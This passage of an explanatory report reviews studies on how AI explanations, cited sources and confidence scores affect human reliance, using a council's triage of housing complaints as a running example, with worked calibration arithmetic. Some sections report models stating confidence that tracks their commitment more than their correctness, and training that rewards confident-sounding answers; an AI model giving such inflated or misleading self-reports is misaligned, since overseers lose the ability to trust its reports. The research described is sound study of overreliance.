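Here the model's explanations helped a great deal. Students accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones, so they weren't just becoming more trusting. They also did better than the AI, which scored 60%. A logic question contains everything needed to check the explanation, so a reader can follow it step by step and see where it fails. The heating complaint is similar, because its text gives the resident's age and the day the heating failed.

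But ease of checking doesn't fully explain the result, because experts' explanations should have been at least as easy to check, yet they helped much less. Each group had only 20 students, and even the most successful group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes. The logic study used a different model and different explanations from the puzzle studies, so the type of task may not be the only reason their results differ.

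### Sources and quoted passages

If the effort of checking matters, giving readers something to check against should help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 308 American adults and a fictional assistant called Theta. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing Theta's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

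| What Theta gave | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation helped people both when Theta was right and when it was wrong. When Theta gave an explanation with its sources, people rejected fewer of its mistakes than when it gave sources alone. They were also slightly less likely to open a link, though this difference could be due to chance.

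Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Opening links increased the time they spent on a question from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes. People chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The links worked and led to mostly accurate pages, which isn't true of every source a language model cites.

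The best format depends on how often the model is right. When Theta was right half the time, participants did best with sources alone, at about 53% correct. If the rates in the table also held for a model that was right 85% of the time, participants would do best with explanations and sources together, at about 71%. They would score 85% if they accepted every answer without reading anything. Participants would fall short of that partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so their own hunches were often wrong. A caseworker's judgement about a cold flat should be considerably better, so her disagreement with the model is more useful.

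Opening a link takes effort, so Warren and colleagues put their evidence on the same screen as the verdict, in two documents that participants could open with a click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more often than any other information.

Explanations still reduced how much people read. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who read explanations, which quoted or summarised the key passages. Since the groups made similar decisions, the explanations apparently saved some reading without measurable harm. However, the study had no comparison group without access to the documents, so it can't show that this access prevented overreliance.

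The documents did not name their authors, and participants looked for other signs of reliability. Some trusted a document more because it contained statistics, though they didn't know where the figures came from. A precise number in an explanation may also lead a caseworker who doesn't look it up to trust the explanation more.

For the council, the obvious source is the complaint. The explanation field could quote "has been off since Friday" instead of paraphrasing it as "several days", and the software could highlight the quoted words in the complaint. The software could also reject any explanation that quotes words not found in the complaint, which would catch invented facts before a caseworker saw them. Neither measure would reveal a fact that the explanation leaves out, so the caseworker still has to read the complaint.

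### Contradictions that readers can see

An explanation sometimes contains evidence that its answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered "yes", but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. A reader can work out from those figures, without opening any source, that Brazil's share is roughly half.

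Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. Participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in ChatGPT's text, so those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Still, several participants mentioned the Brazil figures when they explained why they had disagreed.

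The 69.7% may be the more striking figure, because it means most people accepted the wrong answer even with the contradiction in front of them. The council could have software compare the explanation with the label and highlight any conflict, such as "not urgent" beside "resident is 81 and has no heating". Kim and colleagues propose such highlighting but did not test it. It would also miss the most worrying cases, where the explanation matches the label because it omits the facts that conflict with it.

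### Arguments for and against

Asking for arguments on both sides can also reveal omitted facts. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommended this for human decisions but did not test it. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested a version of it on people who had to report illegal posts. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act lets users notify a platform of illegal content, but they must explain why it is illegal, which is difficult without legal training.

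The 450 participants, all living in Germany, each looked through a simulated feed of twelve posts. Two posts were illegal under German law, for example because they contained hate speech or offered drugs. Participants had to choose the legal provision that an illegal post broke and write down their reasons. One group worked without AI. Another saw a single highlighted provision with a short justification. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. In both AI groups, the help was right for one illegal post and pointed to the wrong provision for the other.

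| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw arguments on both sides did far better, even though the researchers had given the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than its rivals. The benefit was clearest when the wrong provision was close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. These errors also misled people most. The benefit was smaller when the wrong provision had nothing to do with the post, because participants rejected many of those suggestions anyway. Similarly, a caseworker would immediately reject an explanation about a dripping tap, but might accept "a relative is in contact with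 the resident" as a good reason to wait.

The arguments themselves may not have caused the improvement, because the two formats also differed in whether the software highlighted an answer. Without a highlighted provision, participants had to choose for themselves instead of accepting a default. A fourth group that saw the list of arguments with one provision highlighted would have helped to separate these effects. The accuracy tests also left out the group without AI, so they don't show whether either format was better than no help.

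The two-sided format didn't improve every outcome. Independent raters found that participants who saw two-sided arguments wrote no better reasons than either other group. These participants also did not choose milder action against the post when the AI pointed to an overly broad provision. These results would be discouraging if the council hoped the format would help staff write better letters to complainants.

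Whether the format is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If *p* is the share of right suggestions, the two formats lead to equally many correct decisions when

**82.0*p* + 74.0(1 − *p*) = 86.7*p* + 46.0(1 − *p*)**

which gives a *p* of about 86%. Below that, the two-sided format comes out ahead, and above it the single suggestion does. This takes the gap between 86.7% and 82.0% at face value, although it could be chance. If there is no real gap, the two-sided format is ahead at any level of accuracy short of perfection.

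Suppose the council's model gets 850 of 1,000 labels right, and caseworkers behave like these participants:

| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that staff correct (of 150) | 69 | 111 |
| Right labels that staff change to wrong ones (of 850) | 113 | 153 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 806 | 808 |

The totals are almost equal, and the two-sided format would take about nine hours longer, but the mistakes are different. If the model's errors are mostly missed emergencies, correcting 42 more of them could easily justify the extra nine hours and 40 more mistakes elsewhere. If they are mostly false alarms, it probably wouldn't. The council could also use the two-sided format only where a mistake would be most serious, for example when the model labels a complaint about an elderly or disabled tenant "not urgent".

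### Readers who know the subject and readers who don't

An experienced housing officer knows that one flat without heating can be an emergency if the tenant is 81, while a new clerk might need to look this up or ask someone. Expertise makes an explanation easier to check, much as a good quotation does, so one would expect experts to benefit more from explanations and to accept fewer bad ones.

The reader experiments barely test this expectation. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to rate their own knowledge of each subject. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, discrimination was 0.600 for those who rated themselves above 50% and 0.579 for the others, which isn't a reliable difference. The PaLM2 results were similar. But self-rated knowledge is not the same as actual knowledge, and the typical participant expected to get well under half of the questions right, so few had the kind of subject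 knowledge a housing officer has.

Confidence is also a poor substitute for knowledge when people decide whether to accept an AI's answer. In the first puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI and had little confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, while the most confident students switched only 36% of the time. Their reluctance protected them from some of the AI's mistakes but also led them to reject some correct answers. An officer with twenty years' experience may be equally reluctant to change her mind, so the council would want to know how often she is right when she disagrees with the model.

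Knowing how language models work is separate from knowing the subject being classified, and it affects what readers take an explanation to be. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked what they thought of its responses. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, treated the supporting details as at least a partial account of how ChatGPT had reached its answer. Three participants who knew a lot about the technology firmly rejected this. A housing officer who is an expert on damp and boilers could still assume that an explanation shows how the model reached its answer. The evidence on whether such explanations do show this is mixed.

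For a new clerk, or for the daughter who made the complaint, the most useful explanation is probably one they can check without expertise, such as "The heating has been off since Friday and the resident is 81". Judging whether those facts make the complaint urgent is harder, and the housing officer is best placed to do it.

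## Is the confidence score accurate?

A caseworker can check the explanation against the complaint, but she can't check a confidence score that way. If a label with a score of 80% turns out to be wrong, the score may still be accurate, because one in five such labels should be wrong. To judge the scores, someone has to check many labels and compare how often they are right with the scores they were given.

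### Calibration and discrimination on the council's labels

Suppose housing officers check all 1,000 of the council's labels and find 775 right and 225 wrong. The model gave only three different scores:

| Confidence score | Labels | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 90 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 90 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 45 | 55% | 5 points |

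The model is overconfident at every level. The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, which is the average gap weighted by the number of labels:

**ECE = (600/1,000 × 0.10) + (300/1,000 × 0.10) + (100/1,000 × 0.05) = 0.095**

An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. Here, the scores are off by 9.5 percentage points on average. (When a model gives many different scores, researchers first sort them into bands, usually ten.)

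A manager can use the ECE to judge whether she can rely on the percentages as stated. If she relied on them here, she would expect 570 + 240 + 60 = 870 right labels and plan for 130 errors, but she would have 225 errors.

The AUC measures discrimination by comparing every right label with every wrong one. With 775 right labels and 225 wrong ones, there are 775 × 225 = 174,375 possible pairs:

- The right label has the higher score in 510 × (90 + 45) + 210 × 45 = 78,300 pairs.
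- Both labels have the same score in 510 × 90 + 210 × 90 + 55 × 45 = 67,275 pairs.
- The wrong label has the higher score in the remaining 28,800 pairs.

Ties count as half:

**AUC = (78,300 + ½ × 67,275) / 174,375 ≈ 0.64**

Guessing would give 0.5, so the scores are somewhat useful for deciding which labels to check. If staff have time to check 400 labels and choose those with scores of 80% or 60%, they will find 135 of the 225 errors, compared with about 90 in a random 400. The remaining 90 errors all have a score of 95%, so staff who check only low scores will miss them.

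The council can correct poor calibration afterwards with simple arithmetic, but it can't correct poor discrimination that way. If the software showed 85%, 70% and 55% instead of 95%, 80% and 60%, the ECE would fall to zero, but the AUC would stay at 0.64 because the labels would still be in the same order. When the council chooses between two kinds of score, it should therefore give more weight to discrimination.

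### What written scores track

The confidence a model states often does a poor job of separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, two sets of hard multiple-choice questions to answer without written reasoning. The models rated their confidence in words and as a number from 0 to 100, and Kumaran compared these ratings with token probabilities.

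| Confidence score | AUC across models and question sets |
|---|---|
| Ten-step scale in words | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 |

On one set of questions, Gemma 4 gave a score of 100 more than 98% of the time, so its scores were almost useless for finding errors.

Written scores predict correctness poorly, so they might reflect something else. In a later step, each model was given its own answer again and either passed it on to a user or replied "I don't know". The models had no information about this step when they gave their scores. Written scores predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUC was 0.13 for scores in words and 0.20 for numerical scores, but only 0.02 for token probabilities.

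This result could arise simply because a model withholds its answer whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. Its score would then predict that decision very well, even if the score reflected only the evidence for the answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each written score that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it predicted whether the answer was right little better than chance. Four reasoning models also showed this gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness.

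So a score of 90% beside "urgent" may mainly mean that the model would give the same answer if asked again, and the score may be just as high when the answer is wrong. However, the models in this experiment got only 29% to 65% of the questions right, and sorting complaints should be easier, so the result may not carry over.

Evidence from classification also suggests that written scores and token probabilities measure different things. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 freely available models on eight tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Across individual items, the average correlation was 0.135 (1 means the two scores rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated). When the researchers averaged the scores for each combination of model, task and prompt, the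 correlation rose to 0.48. The figure for individual items is the relevant one for a manager who needs to know which of her 1,000 complaints to check.

This is partly because the scores vary so little. Smaller models without instruction training often gave 8 or 10 on a scale of 0 to 10, regardless of the item. In larger models with instruction training, token probabilities were often close to 1.

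Agreement between a model's written confidence score and its token probabilities isn't evidence that its label is right. In one task, models had to pick the funniest misspelling of a name. They did badly, even though the two scores agreed fairly well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both scores may have tracked how familiar the names looked.

### What can move a written score

A model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six freely available models a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The question and answer were the same each time, but the answer appeared either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's.

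| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Average increase when the answer appeared as the model's own |
|---|---|
| P(True), the probability of the token "True" | 15.8 points |
| Written percentage | 18.1 points |
| Scale in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points |

The effect varied widely between models. For written percentages, it was 32 points for Gemma 3 27B and 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

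An easy remedy may be for the council to send a second request that presents the complaint and the label as if a member of staff had written both, and ask for the confidence score there. In the study, this reduced the ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26 on average, depending on the method. But the models had to rate all four possible answers to each question, and three were always wrong, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved calibration. Most of the council's labels are right, so the same approach could make its scores too low.

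The tone of the prompt can also affect the score. When Zhang and colleagues put remarks such as criticism or approval before the task, the models' stated confidence rose but did not move closer to the token probabilities. A manager who adds "you have been getting these wrong" to the prompt shouldn't expect more cautious scores. Meyer and colleagues found that even neutral changes between equivalent prompts can affect the score.

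The format of the score may matter even more. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested the small model Qwen3-4B on stories like this one: a pencil is in the red, the white or the blue box, and it is not in the white one. Is it in the blue box? Nobody can know. In 300 such stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty at very different rates:

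| How the model could express doubt | Wrongly certain |
|---|---|
| In the wording of its answer, such as "might be" | 14% |
| By replying "I don't know" | 27% |
| On a scale from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain) | 80% |

The scale did worst even though the researchers counted a 4 as an expression of doubt. They then found features inside the model linked to uncertainty and amplified them. This corrected 32 of the 34 errors in wording and 30 of the 82 cases where the model should have replied "I don't know", but only 1 of the 241 errors on the scale. The model seems to have had an internal representation of doubt that affected its wording but hardly ever changed the number it gave.

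Generalising from one small model that answered without reasoning would be risky. Still, the heating complaint, like the pencil stories, leaves something out, because it doesn't mention whether the flat has another heater. A caseworker could notice this gap from an explanation that included "the resident may have no other heating", even if the score beside it were 5 out of 5.

### Training models to give accurate scores

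Much of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. In the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, this training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities by 0.13. The chat format added another 0.03. One proposed cause is that the automated judges developers use to reward good answers tend to score confident-sounding answers higher, whether or not they are good.

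Developers could reward accurate confidence instead. One way to do so is the *Brier score*, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is right about 70% of a certain kind of complaint. If it always claims 95%, its average penalty is

**0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.27**

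If it claims 70%, the average penalty is

**0.7 × (0.70 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0)² = 0.21**

No other claim gives a lower average, so a model under this penalty does best by giving its true chance of being right.

The company TypeSafe advertises a training method with this aim, called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. It released a model, JEV, in September 2026, but has not published the reward it used. The user supplies a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and JEV returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text.

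*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested the accuracy of the confidence score by repeating seven published political science studies. It compared JEV with GPT-6 Luna, a current low-cost model from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-27B, a freely available model. A label counted as right if it matched human coders' judgement.

The calibration test used eight tasks in which the models read a text and answered each question once. JEV had a lower ECE than Luna's token probabilities on all eight. Qwen did better than JEV on the four tasks that involved comparing two texts. JEV did modestly better than Qwen on three of the four that involved labelling a single text, which is closer to what the council does. An ordinary language model can therefore come close to one trained specifically for calibration, and not all language models share Luna's problem.

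The largest gap appeared in a task where the models saw only a country's name and a question, for example about academic freedom there in 2023. They had to match the level that experts had chosen on a scale.

| Model | Matched the experts | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 54.3% | 0.057 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.1% | 0.152 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 51.6% | 0.390 | 0.61 |

Luna gave its chosen level an average probability of 91% but was right only 52% of the time. The three models were almost equally accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed Luna's overconfidence. The models differed much less in AUC than in ECE. JEV's percentages matched its actual accuracy far more closely than Luna's did (ECE), but they were only somewhat better at showing which answers were wrong (AUC).

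Luna did better in another task, where it wrote its probabilities down. The models sorted 37,709 descriptions of terrorist incidents into nine types of attack, and Luna named up to three types for each incident, with a probability for each. These scores had a lower ECE than JEV's. The study didn't compare Luna's written scores with its token probabilities on the same task, so the type of task could account for the difference. The format may also have helped, since it made Luna consider alternatives. The council could try this format by asking for "urgent: 0.7, not urgent: 0.3" instead of one score for the chosen label.

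One of the nine types was "Unknown", for incidents whose description didn't make the type clear. Human coders had assigned it to 4,328 incidents. Even with definitions of all the types in the prompt, Luna chose "Unknown" for only 2.9% of those incidents and JEV for 0.9%. If the council added a third label, "cannot tell from the complaint", the model might almost never use it.

No kind of score was best everywhere. In Kumaran's experiment, token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than written scores did, but Luna's token probabilities were a poor guide on most tasks. The council may also be unable to get token probabilities. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, OpenAI doesn't return them for Luna when the model reasons before it answers, and Anthropic doesn't report them at all. In those cases, the council would have to use written scores or agreement among repeated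 answers.

JEV would give the council a probability for every label but no explanation. If another model wrote the explanation, it would be justifying a label it had not chosen. JEV also returns a "confidence" value with some answers, which is the chosen answer's probability rescaled. It adds no information, and showing staff both numbers could confuse them.

Training for calibration has probably helped, but TypeSafe's secrecy makes it hard to say how much of JEV's performance comes from the method. Good results on tweets and manifestos also don't show that a score is accurate for housing complaints, and only the council can test whether it is.

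### Correcting the scores with local data

The council can correct its scores without changing the model. The procedure is called *recalibration*:

1. Staff draw a random sample of recent complaints and label them by hand, without seeing the model's labels or scores.
2. They group the complaints by the model's score.
3. In each group, they work out how often the model's label matches theirs.
4. The software replaces the original score with this percentage. In the council's example, 95% becomes 85%, 80% becomes 70% and 60% becomes 55%.
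5. Staff check the new scores on a fresh sample, and repeat the whole procedure when the model, the prompt or the mix of complaints changes.

This also works for scores that aren't percentages. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that asks for a label and a confidence rating from 1 ("Not at all confident") to 5 ("Very high confidence"). A 4 on this scale has no fixed meaning. If 80 of 100 labels rated 4 are right, the software can show 80% instead of the 4.

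The hand labels need care, because the new scores can't be more reliable than the labels behind them. Majumdar and colleagues had two people label posts from the social network Bluesky. The two disagreed on 163 of the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and a third person decided those cases. In one of the tasks that Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated, two human judgements of the same pair of survey answers matched only 75% of the time. Before the council blames the model for a mismatch, it should find out how often two housing officers agree about what is urgent.

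#### How many complaints to check

A sample gives only an estimate. For a share *p* of right labels in a sample of *n*, the usual 95% margin of error is

**1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)**

If staff check 100 labels and 85 are right, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 7 percentage points either way. The true share of correct labels could easily be anywhere from 78% to 92%. To halve the margin, staff would have to check four times as many labels.

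The groups are smaller than the whole sample, so their margins are wider. A random sample of 100 complaints would contain about 60 with a score of 95%, 30 with a score of 80% and 10 with a score of 60%. With only ten complaints, the margin for the 60% group is about 31 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless. It would be better to check 100 from each group, which would bring the margins to about 7, 9 and 10 points. At three minutes per complaint, this would take one officer 15 hours. If staff still can't tell two groups apart, they can merge them.

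They should also check "urgent" and "not urgent" labels separately. Suppose the 600 labels with a score of 95% consist of 100 "urgent" labels, of which 50 (50%) are right, and 500 "not urgent" labels, of which 460 (92%) are right. Together, 510 of 600 are right, so the software would show a corrected score of 85% for all of them. That would mislead staff, because 85% is too high for the "urgent" labels and too low for the "not urgent" ones.

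With a small sample, the council can use *temperature scaling* instead, which adjusts all the scores with a single number, *T*. For a choice between two labels, the formula is

**new odds = (old odds)^(1/*T*)**

A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. With *T* = 1.7, these become about 5.7 to 1, or 85%. The same *T* turns 80% into 69% and 60% into 56%, very close to the council's actual results. Staff choose the *T* that best fits their hand-labelled sample. Estimating this one number takes fewer complaints than estimating each group separately. But the formula can't fit an irregular pattern, for example if scores of 80% were accurate but scores of 95% were far too high.

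Kumaran applied temperature scaling to the token probabilities before comparing them with written scores. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite earlier work in which a temperature adjustment largely restored the calibration that a model had lost in chat training. But temperature scaling doesn't help if every complaint gets the same score, because the corrected scores will also be identical.

#### When to repeat the check

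A corrected score is valid only for the conditions in which staff measured it. A new version of the model or a new prompt is a reason to measure again. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules to their moderation prompts, the share of posts that models flagged roughly halved. Moderators would have learned little about the remaining flags from a table of corrected scores for the short prompt.

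A change in the mix of cases is easier to miss because the system itself stays the same. Using the same prompt, GPT-5.6 was right in 31% of its flags on randomly chosen Bluesky posts, compared with 87% on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. The main reason is that human annotators considered only 2.7% of the random posts harmful, but 83.7% of the moderated ones. A supplier who tested a product mostly on difficult or suspicious cases could therefore quote an accuracy that the council would not get on its ordinary mail.

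The mix can also change over time. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that JEV matched human coders on 89.0% of an older sample of tweets when judging whether they were about content moderation, but on only 76.2% of tweets from January 2023. Luna's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.2%. The human coders also agreed with each other less often on the newer tweets, so these were probably harder to judge. The council's complaints may change similarly between summer, when many are about bins, and winter, when more are about boilers.

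To notice such changes, staff should keep checking a few randomly chosen labels every month, including some with high scores. If they check only low-scoring labels, they won't notice when the accuracy of high-scoring ones drops from 85% to 70%.

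## How people without training read a confidence score

Suppose the council has corrected its scores, and the heating complaint now appears as "Urgent, 85%". When staff checked labels with this score, about 85 in every 100 were right. But the caseworker sees only the number, so she has to guess what it means.

### What people think the number means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, all regular users of AI. The interviewees understood a chatbot's confidence in four different ways, which would lead a caseworker to treat the heating complaint differently:

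| What "confidence" means to the reader | What she would take "85%" to mean | What she might do |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of being right | 15 in 100 labels like this are wrong | Check if a mistake would be serious |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | Most of the explanation is true, but some detail is false | Look for the false detail |
| Fidelity to the source | The explanation follows the complaint closely | Trust the explanation's summary |
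| Proof of checking | The system has already verified the label | Skip the check |

The only correct way to read a calibrated confidence score is as the chance that the answer is right. Reading it as proof that the system checked its answer is probably the most dangerous mistake, because it removes the caseworker's reason to check. One interviewee said that if a system was very confident, it must have double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations of the score during the same interview.

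All eight young people wanted to see a chatbot's confidence, and several would use it to decide how much research to do themselves. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact, though some found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. Eight participants are enough to show that these misunderstandings exist, but too few to show how common they are.

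Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 59% thought so for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common ways of checking an answer, and they more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. However, asking for a rating takes an extra step, and the council's caseworkers would see a score on every record without having to ask.

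Renaming the confidence score probably won't solve the problem. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested scores for the explanations that models give when they answer questions about images. Participants saw the same number labeled either "AI confidence" or with the name of a specific quality, such as how well the explanation matched the image. Their accuracy and overreliance were nearly identical with either label. They seem to have responded to the size of the number and paid little attention to its name, so "Reliability: 85%" would probably have much the same effect as "Confidence: 85%".

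### How much a score changes a first impression

In the main experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 American adults each studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions gave a wrong answer. Participants saw one of six displays:

- no indicator
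- a small label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the chatbot's sources
- source icons with a sentence that suggested high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree"

They rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

On a five-point scale, participants who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so high confidence made answers look more accurate by about as much as being right did. Both effects were tiny, explaining less than 1% of the differences between ratings. The effect of high confidence did not differ measurably between right and wrong answers.

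The type of display mattered even less. Participants trusted the chatbot slightly more with a high or low label (about 0.13 standard deviations) or source icons (about 0.16) than with a percentage. By the usual convention, even a difference of 0.2 is small. Participants' ratings of the answer's accuracy did not differ reliably between any two displays.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the display no longer had a detectable effect on their trust or overall impression, while correctness had a very large effect on trust (1.9 standard deviations). Scores could still be useful, because although someone who knows an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate, a caseworker usually has to act before she knows.

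Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer turned out to be wrong and rose by 0.45 when it turned out to be right. A confident mistake did the most damage. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. Their participants only rated a single screenshot, though, and had no decision to make. (Four of the six authors did this work at Meta, which has a chatbot of its own.)

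### Scores that match the answers and scores that don't

Scores can have a much larger effect when people have to make a decision. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a supposed AI system with a statement that it was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right for ten puzzles and wrong for the other ten. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

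For eight puzzles, right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence. For seven, it was the other way round. The remaining five had medium confidence.

| | Confidence matched the advice | Confidence did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Share of good responses to the advice | 47% | 25% |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice, compared with keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
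| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, compared with switching | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The last two rows are odds ratios. A value of 1 means the harmful choice was as common as the helpful one, and a higher value means the harmful choice was more common. So when the system gave right advice with low confidence, participants who had started with a wrong answer rejected the advice far more often than they accepted it. When it gave wrong advice with high confidence, participants who had started with the right answer still kept their answer more often than they gave it up.

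This is a problem for the suggestion that scores should be cautious. If the council's software showed "Urgent, low confidence" beside the heating complaint, a caseworker who first thought the complaint could wait might stick to that view and leave someone without heating. A score that is too high can cause the same harm.

Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice, with averages of 2.48 and 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 4. Whether the confidence matched the advice mattered much less (2.21 compared with 2.09). If the council chose between two systems by asking staff which was more helpful, it might end up with the more confident one.

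The gain of 20 points is probably close to the best that scores could achieve. Fregosi and colleagues call a score calibrated if it is high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. That standard requires perfect discrimination as well as calibration, and the council's corrected scores fall far short of it.

The study also had no group that saw advice without a confidence statement, so it can't show that even well-matched scores were better than none. Everyone got the same puzzles in the same order, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

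Some evidence favours deliberately exaggerating a model's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues cite 2022 work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which an AI system that appeared more confident than it should have been sometimes improved people's accuracy. The proposed explanation is that people interpret probabilities poorly, so an accurate number may not have the effect it should. But exaggeration only helps if the advice is mostly right, and a council would find it hard to justify showing its staff numbers it knew to be false.

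A score can also affect how sure readers are of their own judgement. In *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment described earlier, Warren and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's stated certainty was high, and about 5.6 when it was lower. If a manager asked caseworkers how sure they were, their answers might therefore partly reflect the model's score.

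### One score for the answer or many scores inside it

The council could also mark the uncertain parts of an explanation instead of giving one number for the label. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these approaches in a study of 192 Americans, nearly all with a university degree. Each participant answered eight difficult yes/no questions about medicine with the help of a language model that answered four of them correctly. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

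One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer, and a third saw individual words shaded in red according to their token probabilities. The fourth saw a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each.

| Display of uncertainty | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
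|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Single words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Claims and arguments | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, perhaps because a mostly unshaded text looks reassuring. Showing a single percentage made people less sure of their own answers but didn't reliably change their decisions.

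The diagram had a different drawback, which was that participants who saw it checked other sources less. They clicked a link on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. At the council, an elaborate display of the model's uncertainty could similarly make a caseworker feel she had already examined the complaint.

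Some participants used the scores as intended. One said they "had to really dig" to check an answer when its score was around 50%. Others complained that they didn't know where the numbers came from, or noticed that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers. The researchers deliberately left the scores uncorrected, as they would be in many real systems, so better scores might have helped more. Each display also used a different method to calculate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not account for all the differences in results.

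Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlighted words against two other ways of making people more careful. Their 400 participants answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a fixed reminder to verify it, a third saw uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth got reasoning that never stated the answer. For the law school questions, these were the results when the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

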